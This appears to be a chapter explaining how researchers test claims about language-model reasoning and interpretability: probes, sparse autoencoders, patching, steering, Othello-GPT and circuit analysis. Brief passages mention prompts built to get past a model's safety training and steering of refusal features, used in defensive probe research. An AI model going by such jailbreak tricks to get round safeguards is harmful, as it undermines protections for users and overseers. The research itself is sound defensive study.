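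In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models that led to a public argument about this distinction. They used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* discs has 2^*N* − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the moves.

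Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models have basic limits in following exact procedures and that their reasoning doesn't carry over consistently from one puzzle to another.

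Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author. He argued that the models had run into a limit on the length of their answers, and pointed to outputs in which a model wrote that it would stop to save space. He also noted that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, but the study had counted the models' answers as failures. Finally, Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and they wrote correct ones, though he ran only a few trials.

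The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, and those results should not count against the models. But it doesn't explain all the failures on River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves. The same model could write about 100 correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi.

The limit on output length explains only some of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for 13 discs needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the models could write. The solution for eight discs needs only about 2,600, and models were already making mistakes at around that size. Their reasoning also used tokens, but the failures on smaller puzzles probably had another cause.

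Small errors might explain why models fail on longer puzzles. They add up over a long solution, as they do over a ten-token answer in which every token has to be right. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi on 77% of attempts, the ten-disc version on 36% and the 13-disc version almost never. Such errors wouldn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why Claude made mistakes so much earlier on River Crossing than on Tower of Hanoi.

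In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. When they let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer had to be long, the models still struggled at around eight discs. Models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when they were given solvable versions. The River Crossing result supports Lawsen, and the Tower of Hanoi result partly supports Shojaee and colleagues. Writing a program for 15 discs also requires a different ability from carrying out 32,767 moves without a mistake. A person who knows the method might do the first easily and fail at the second.

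The results show at most that the original models often couldn't carry out a long sequence of moves correctly without tools, even when they knew the method and had room for the answer. They don't support the much broader claim that the models can't reason. The models were from early 2025 or before, so the exact problem sizes at which they failed are out of date. Dai and Fan's results suggest that newer models have similar limits on some tasks but not on others. Three recent models could carry out long chains of steps if they could write down the current value and find it again. Counting identical items doesn't allow this, and switching on reasoning left the median counting limit unchanged across 77 models, although it typically used over 200 times as many tokens.

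### What a well-controlled test cannot show

Even if a test passes every check, two different processes inside a model could produce the same answers, just as a look-up table and an equation can give the same answers about falling objects. Testers can add questions to tell such processes apart, but only if they have thought of those processes.

In one of Dai and Fan's experiments, Gemini 3.7 Flash often miscounted long sequences by exactly 100. Perhaps it had the right total and made a slip when writing the number, as a person might write 213 instead of 313. If so, the error should change when the model writes its answer differently. Dai and Fan asked for the total in ordinary digits, in English words and in spaced digits. Past the model's limit, the answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors with ordinary digits, 31 of 62 with words and 42 of 58 with spaced digits.

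The model had therefore lost the hundred before it wrote its final answer. It reasons in text first, so it might have lost the hundred in that text or in the computation behind it. We can't tell which from these answers alone.

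## Finding what a model encodes and what it uses

When a model with published weights miscounts by exactly 100, researchers can look for the running total in its activations. A probe can show whether the total can be read from them at each point in the sequence. To find out whether the model's answer depends on the total, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

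### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations carry information about parts of speech, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. They start with sentences in which people have labelled every word. They run the model on these sentences and save its activations for each word at one layer. Then they train a small classifier to predict the label from the saved activations, without changing the model's weights. Finally, they test the classifier on new sentences, because it could do well on the training sentences just by memorising them.

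The simplest classifier is a linear probe. For a property with two values, such as noun or not, it computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds the constant *b*. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns the total into a probability. For example, with two activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and *b* = −1, the total is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the negative log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, the same kind of penalty that developers use to train language models.

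A linear probe's weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it. The model's later layers also begin by multiplying activations by weights and adding up the results, so if the probe works, they could easily extract the same information, though they may not do so.

### When the probe does the work

The words of a sentence largely determine their parts of speech. Any activations that preserve the sentence therefore contain the parts of speech in some form, even if the model has not worked them out. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from such activations. The probe might identify each word and memorise its most common label.

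Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 parts of speech used in the real task. "Run" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence, and "the" a plural noun. The language model had no reason to learn these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that gets 92% on parts of speech and 71% on random labels has a selectivity of 21 points.

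Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Some were linear, and others were small neural networks with a hidden layer between the activations and the answer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

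All three probes do equally well on parts of speech. But the probe with 1,000 neurons can learn almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to ten neurons hardly affected its accuracy on the real task and made it much more selective.

Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one appears to encode a property best. Linear probes for parts of speech were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because words are easier to identify from it.

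A selectivity of 21 points doesn't mean that 21 of the 92 points come from the model and the rest from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions the need to penalise memorisation, and argues that a more complex probe is less likely to misrepresent what the model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels rule out help from the activations. Its prompt-based method scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be described given the activations, so a probe that needs a lot of effort also scores worse. In practice, even a rough control is better than none. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared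 two kinds of control in English, French and Spanish, found that they largely agreed on which probes were better, and recommends using them rather than accuracy alone.

### Finding features without labels

Researchers can train a probe only for a property that they have thought of and labelled. They use sparse autoencoders to look for patterns in activations without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from these features:

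*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard design, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many features or large feature values, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each feature has its own direction in *W*₂, so the autoencoder describes any list of activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Researchers hope these directions match concepts better than single neurons do. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues modified the design because the penalty has side effects, such as that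 it can make the values of active features too small for the best reconstruction.

A new feature is just a number in a list, so researchers label it by collecting the texts in which it is most active and having a person or another language model describe what they have in common. They can test the description by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active for trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and researchers described it as transit infrastructure. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it was also active for wormholes. A label can easily leave out such cases if the collected texts don't include them.

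Averaging label quality over all features can also mislead, because it ignores how often each feature is active. Suppose 99 of 100 features have clear labels but are each active on one token in a thousand, while the remaining feature has no clear label and is active on half of all tokens. The unlabelled feature then accounts for more than four-fifths of all the times a feature is active, even though a simple average would count 99% of the features as understood.

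### Google DeepMind's disappointing results

Sparse autoencoders were once central to interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In an early progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale them up to larger models and to study how they work. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team would give this research lower priority. They had wanted to see whether sparse autoencoders could help with a practical task, and chose detecting user prompts with a harmful purpose.

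Smith and colleagues trained probes on activations from Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, using 4,046 prompts. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts of different kinds. Some were harmful requests that used tricks absent from the training prompts to try to get past the model's safety training. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful question in capital letters. They expected a probe that used only a few features to be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training prompts, and therefore to do better on new ones.

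An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A probe on the best single feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe on about 20 features could fit them and did well on further prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations *ĥ*, and it did worse than the probe on the originals, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the information the task required.

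The features did help Smith and colleagues find faults in their data. For instance, prompts in one of their collections ended in brackets more often than prompts in the other, so a probe could have separated the two without detecting harm. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could reveal such problems about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about that study, they recall that sparse autoencoders often looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared whenever they found a strong alternative to compare them with.

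Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the harmful-prompt test didn't measure how well sparse autoencoders describe a model's activations. He argued that even a perfect description in terms of human concepts might not help a probe generalise to new kinds of prompt. Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that his doubts about autoencoders also came from other failed applications and from known defects such as missing features. He thought a small gap between the two kinds of probe would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested the autoencoder hadn't found the right concepts. Marks is right that the test alone doesn't show that the autoencoder found the wrong concepts. The model may not represent "harmful purpose" as a single concept, in which case a linear probe could combine many concepts while each autoencoder feature correctly captured one.

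A more direct test uses artificial data for which researchers know the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that three of four sparse autoencoder designs recovered at most 9% of these features, although the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. Real activations may differ from the artificial data, and researchers still disagree about how useful the method is. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and reported that conclusions are hard to draw because the studies differ in their assumptions, goals and experimental settings. It is safest to treat a labelled feature as a hypothesis about what a model encodes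 and test it in other ways.

### Removing, copying and adding

Beckmann and Queloz discuss a stricter standard for representation than whether a probe can read an internal state. Under this standard, a state represents something only if it helps cause the model's behaviour and the way the model uses it explains why the model succeeds. Testing whether a state meets this standard requires interventions.

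In an ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and see what the model can no longer do. They may set its activations to zero or replace them with their average over many texts. A drop in performance suggests that the component matters, but zero may be a value it never normally produces, so later layers may fail only because their input is unusual. Using the average reduces this problem. If performance doesn't drop, the model may still normally use the component, since other parts can sometimes make up for the loss.

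Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Take the story of Maxi's chocolate. In the "clean" version Maxi is away when somebody moves it, so the answer is "blue". In the "corrupted" version he watches, so the answer is "green". Researchers run the model on both versions and save its activations at one place in the clean run. They then run the corrupted version again with these activations copied in, and calculate how much of the original difference this restores:

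effect = (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted)

A common measure is the model's score for "blue" minus its score for "green", before it converts scores into probabilities. Suppose this difference is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 3 after patching. The effect of the patch is then (3 − (−1))/(4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 0.8. An effect of 0 would mean the patch made no difference, and 1 would mean it completely restored the clean result.

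An effect of 0.8 doesn't mean that researchers have found 80% of the mechanism. If information passes through one layer and then another, patching either of them might give 0.8. The effect also depends on how it is measured. If the model had to choose between the two words, the same scores would give "blue" a probability of 0.98 in the clean run, 0.27 in the corrupted run and 0.95 after patching. Measured with these probabilities, the effect would be 0.96.

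Steering means adding a chosen direction *v* to the activations while the model is running:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets how far steering pushes the model's activations in a given direction, which can come from a probe or from a feature in a sparse autoencoder. Researchers can also fix a feature at a chosen value, as they did when they set Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum. Beckmann and Queloz take the result as evidence that the model actively uses the feature. The result shows that the feature can affect the output, but a value that high never occurs in ordinary use. Removing the feature while the model answers questions about the bridge would better test what the feature normally does.

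Steering can have side effects too. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strengthening features involved in refusal made a model more resistant to attempts to get around its safety training, but worse on a range of benchmarks, even when the inputs were safe. Researchers therefore need to check that the output changes as predicted, and that a random change of similar size doesn't have the same effect.

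### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used interventions to test what their probes had found in Othello-GPT, a model trained on games of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. The model had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers trained it only to predict the next move, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

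One version trained on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another model without any game that opened with the move C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. When tested on games that did open with C5, this model's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

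They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights, so training seemed to have added little that they could read. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, or about one square per board, but about 25% wrong on the random network. Like a control task, this comparison shows how much the probe can do by itself, and it suggests that training had produced something much closer to a representation of the board.

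Li and colleagues edited this internal board to see whether the model used it. They chose a square and gradually adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They had to do this in several successive layers, because each later layer also drew on unedited information and partly undid the change. Then they compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. If there were eight legal moves, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them, so each wrong move counted as two errors.

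Judged against the new board, the model's predictions had an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second set of 1,000 cases, Li and colleagues created boards that no legal game could reach, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The model couldn't have learned the right moves for these boards by copying games, so it must have been using its internal board in a general way to work out which moves were legal.

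The edits could also show which squares mattered for a prediction. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of the model's chosen move fell. For the model trained on random legal moves, the squares that mattered were almost always exactly those that made the move legal. For a version trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense because strong players consider the whole board when choosing among legal moves.

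### "Mine" and "yours"

Because the linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the model encoded the board in an essentially nonlinear way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the probes had failed because of their labels. Its linear probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. They got up to 99.6% of the squares right, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained on black, white and empty.

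The labels matter because a linear probe can't work out a disc's colour from whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and Black's turn is +1 and White's is −1, then multiplying the two numbers gives +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can add activations together but can't multiply one by another, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can recover the colour. Coding squares as "mine" and "yours" also suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

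Nanda and colleagues also edited the board much more simply, by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the earlier method. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc, and errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. These interventions are better evidence for the new labels than the probe's accuracy alone, because they show that adding a direction changes the model's predictions as its label implies.

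A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information, because the researchers' labels may not match the way the model represents it. Nanda and colleagues warn about projecting human preconceptions onto a model. Even when one set of labels works, others may work too.

Othello-GPT is a small model of a very simple world. The moves completely determine the board, so a short program can label every square correctly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. The result therefore doesn't depend on one model design, though other training conditions can produce less coherent models. These experiments don't establish whether a chatbot has a similarly accurate internal model of subjects such as contracts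 or medicine, for which nobody has a program that produces all the right labels.

### Beliefs in ordinary stories

Zhu and colleagues applied the same approach to ordinary language, using stories like the one about Noor and the oat milk. Steering doubled Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on false-belief questions. A statement such as "The pitcher contains oat milk" can be true or false in reality, and true or false according to Noor, which gives four combinations. The steering direction that worked came from a linear probe trained to tell these combinations apart. Zhu and colleagues used it to push the activations towards the combination in which Noor believes the statement but it is false.

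A push like this might just make the model more likely to answer that characters are wrong, which would raise its accuracy when the character's belief is false and lower it when the belief is true. Counting how often the model gets both versions of the same story right can distinguish this from a real improvement. For Mistral, that figure rose from 31% to 58%. Zhu and colleagues used the same direction whether or not Noor saw the swap, so the push couldn't have indicated which version the model was given. Mistral must already have had information that distinguished the two versions, and the push let that information affect more of its answers.

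The results for a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, were weaker. Steering raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered it on true beliefs from 73% to 63%. The share of stories it got right in both versions hardly changed, from 37% to 38%, and a random push gave 40%. Steering seems mostly to have made the model favour one kind of answer. Someone who saw only the false-belief results would have thought the intervention worked as well as it had for Mistral.

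Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the direction they had found with questions about beliefs would work on other kinds of questions. When they used it on questions about what a character would do next, Mistral got both versions right for 33% of the stories, up from 26%. On questions that required working out a belief from an action, the figure rose from 16% to 22%. These gains are small, but they suggest that the direction has to do with more than the wording of the original question. The parts of the story that affected it most were those a reader would also need to work out the belief: the character's goal and first action, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed that event.

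These results are harder to interpret than those from Othello. After steering, the model still often answered belief questions wrongly, whereas Othello-GPT's predictions matched the edited board almost exactly. It would also help to know whether steering changes answers about what is really in the pitcher, as Steele and colleagues' edits changed answers about the real colour of the cup.

### What the edits leave unexplained

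The Othello edits show that the model encodes the board and that this encoding affects which moves it predicts. The steering results support a similar but weaker claim about Mistral and beliefs. Neither intervention shows how the model works out the board or the beliefs from its input, or how it then calculates an answer from them.

Nanda and colleagues could explain part of the first step for Othello-GPT. Once a player has placed a disc on a square, the square stays full, so the earlier moves are enough to determine which squares are full. The first layer's attention heads pass this information along. A linear probe can tell empty squares from full ones with 76.8% accuracy before these heads are applied and 98.9% afterwards. Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the coding into "mine" and "yours".

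Working out colours is harder, because a disc can flip several times in a game. A program would normally update the board after each move, but an eight-layer model can't make up to 60 updates in sequence. Nanda and colleagues found that the model also encodes which discs the latest move has flipped, and that changing this information affects its predictions. They describe this as a hint about how the model computes the rest of the board, not a full explanation.

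Nanda and colleagues also checked the second step, from the board to the legal moves. If the model always used the board to find legal moves, the complete board should appear in its activations no later than the moves do. In the first half of a game it usually does. But from about the 30th move, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares needed to make each move legal.

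Late in the game, when few squares are empty, the model often finds the legal moves before it has worked out the board. It may use a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square has the opponent's discs around it. Yet edits to the model's representation of the board still work at this stage, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may have several circuits for the same task, or that it makes a quick guess in the early layers and corrects it later using the board. In either case, an edit can still change the model's moves.

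## Judging whether a mechanism has been shown

To explain mechanistically how Othello-GPT gets from the board to a legal move, researchers would have to show that the parts they name are enough to produce the behaviour. Otherwise, they could easily mistake a plausible account of a few parts for a complete explanation.

### Three tests for a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues explained how GPT-2, a small, old model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit they identified contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name into the answer.

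They tested this circuit against three standards. One was faithfulness, which means that the circuit still produces the behaviour after researchers switch off everything outside it. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured as the difference between the two names' scores.

A circuit is complete if it includes every part of the model that matters for the task. To check this, researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and see whether performance drops by the same amount in both. If it drops less in the full model, something outside the circuit is contributing to the task.

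A circuit is minimal if every part of it contributes. For each head, there should be some set of other heads such that, after they are removed, also removing that head makes a clear difference.

Researchers need all three standards because any one of them is too easy to meet alone. The entire model, for example, is perfectly faithful to itself but isn't an explanation. Completeness is the hardest to check, since 26 heads have 67 million subsets and researchers can try only a few of them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues searched for subsets whose removal left the circuit and the model performing differently. They found some and concluded that their explanation still had gaps.

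These standards determine which parts belong to the circuit. Checking whether researchers have correctly described what each part does takes further experiments.

### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

The clearest success so far involves a small network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these, but its accuracy on other sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

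Nanda and colleagues claim that the trained network adds *a* and *b* in four steps, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for *a*, and likewise for *b*.
2. It combines the two points into the point for their sum, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
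3. It gives every possible answer *c* from 0 to 112 the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which it can compute from the results of step 2.
4. It does this on several circles with different values of *k*, adds up the scores and picks the highest.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, which here happens only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113. For 55 + 71 = 126, the answer 13 gets the top score because 126 − 13 = 113.

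The network needs several circles because on a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. It used five, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with *k* = 14 alone, 13 scores 1 and 21 scores 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. If all five circles count equally, 13 scores 5, while 21 scores 1.4 and 12 scores −2.0.

### The evidence for the algorithm

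The first hint of the algorithm came from the weights that turn numbers into activations. Nanda and colleagues analyzed these weights with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and later parts of the network used five of them. This makes the algorithm plausible but doesn't prove it, because a network could store numbers as waves and then do something else with them.

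They next examined the weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores for the 113 answers. These weights consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and less than 0.55% is left over. Each pattern corresponds to one combination of the neurons' activations. If the claim is right, the combination for the cosine at *k* = 41 should equal a constant times cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*). The fitted result was 44.8 times the first product minus 44.8 times the second, which accounted for 97% of the variation. Across all ten patterns, the figure was between 93% and 98%.

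Individual neurons also fit the proposed mechanism. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced each of these neurons with its formula, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy stayed the same.

Ablations provide the strongest evidence. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the terms for the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, presumably because the other terms were mostly noise. When Nanda and colleagues erased the ten combinations from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

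These results come close to meeting all three standards for a circuit. The five frequencies are enough to produce the answers, removing them leaves nothing useful, and each one contributes. The account also covers what happens at each step and leads to numerical predictions that could have failed. A few details remain unresolved, such as what the other 79 neurons do.

Knowing the mechanism also helped explain the sudden jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network could do at each stage of training with only its five final frequencies. Its performance under this restriction began to improve after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before accuracy on new sums rose. The jump came while the network was discarding what it had memorised, so the new ability had been growing well before it was visible in the test score. They still had no general way to predict when the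 jump would come.

### Other ways to do the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that neural networks can do clock addition in more than one way. They trained networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. In an ordinary one-layer network, they found the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, and named it the Clock. In a very similar network, whose attention they had fixed so that it treated all inputs alike, they found a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza.

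Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. The Clock then adds the angles, while the Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 each add up to 1 o'clock. The lines joining these pairs are parallel, so their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network finds the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

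The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza's scores equal the Clock's multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. With only one circle left in place, it got 32.8% of all sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

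This weakness allowed Zhong and colleagues to tell the algorithms apart. They kept one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who knew only the Clock might have taken 75% as decent support for it. A good fit is much more convincing when researchers have also tested a rival explanation and found that it fits worse.

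Which algorithm a network learned depended on details such as its width and how strongly it used attention. Many networks learned neither algorithm. By Zhong and colleagues' criterion, only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

These findings show that researchers can't assume an explanation of one network applies to another just because both give the same answers. They don't undermine the explanation of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. How different the algorithms are also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the apparently different solutions share a single, more abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports finding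 the trigonometric version in another kind of network, a diffusion model that answers modular addition problems with images.

### Turning a mechanism into a guarantee

An explanation of how a network works should make it easier to prove that the network performs well. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on 151 small networks that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

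The mechanism is a single attention head that attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the answer. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so in the list 10, 20, 30, 31, the number 31 gets about 78% of the attention and 30 gets nearly all the rest.

Running such a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is, but this quickly becomes impossible for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues used what they knew about the mechanism to write shorter proofs. For instance, they could show that if a network correctly handles certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also correctly handle many others.

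| What the proof relies on | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| How the network's three paths combine | 95.3% | 34 million |
| The rest of the mechanism as well | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy. The shorter proofs guarantee much lower accuracy. These figures are lower limits, so a guarantee of 70.2% doesn't mean the network is wrong 29.8% of the time.

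The guarantees drop because a proof tests faithfulness very strictly. It has to assume the worst possible values for the parts that researchers can't explain, while an ablation would use zeros or averages. Small unexplained errors can then add up across the network. When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

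Ayonrinde and Jaburi (*Evaluating Explanations*, 2025) see proofs about a model's performance as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, because a more accurate explanation should allow a tighter guarantee and a simpler one should allow a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this, but their networks had only one layer and no ordinary neurons. Proving that a chatbot performs well would also require a formal definition of a good answer, which nobody has for most questions people ask one.

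### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known attempt to show a mechanism in a full-sized language model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Its neurons respond to many unrelated things, so they trained 30 million features to replace them. These features work much like those of a sparse autoencoder, and the model that uses them in place of neurons is called the replacement model.

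In tests on a smaller model, a replacement of this kind predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. When Lindsey and colleagues study a particular prompt, they therefore add error terms, numbers that make up the difference between the features' output and the neurons' real output. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model's run. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how much each contributes to later features and to the answer.

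With the error terms included, the replacement reproduces the original's answer exactly. Error terms would make even a useless set of features match, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. The graph also can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, since the attention patterns are copied from the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model.

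In one experiment, Haiku had to continue a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model did not improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end, as a model that produces one token at a time might.

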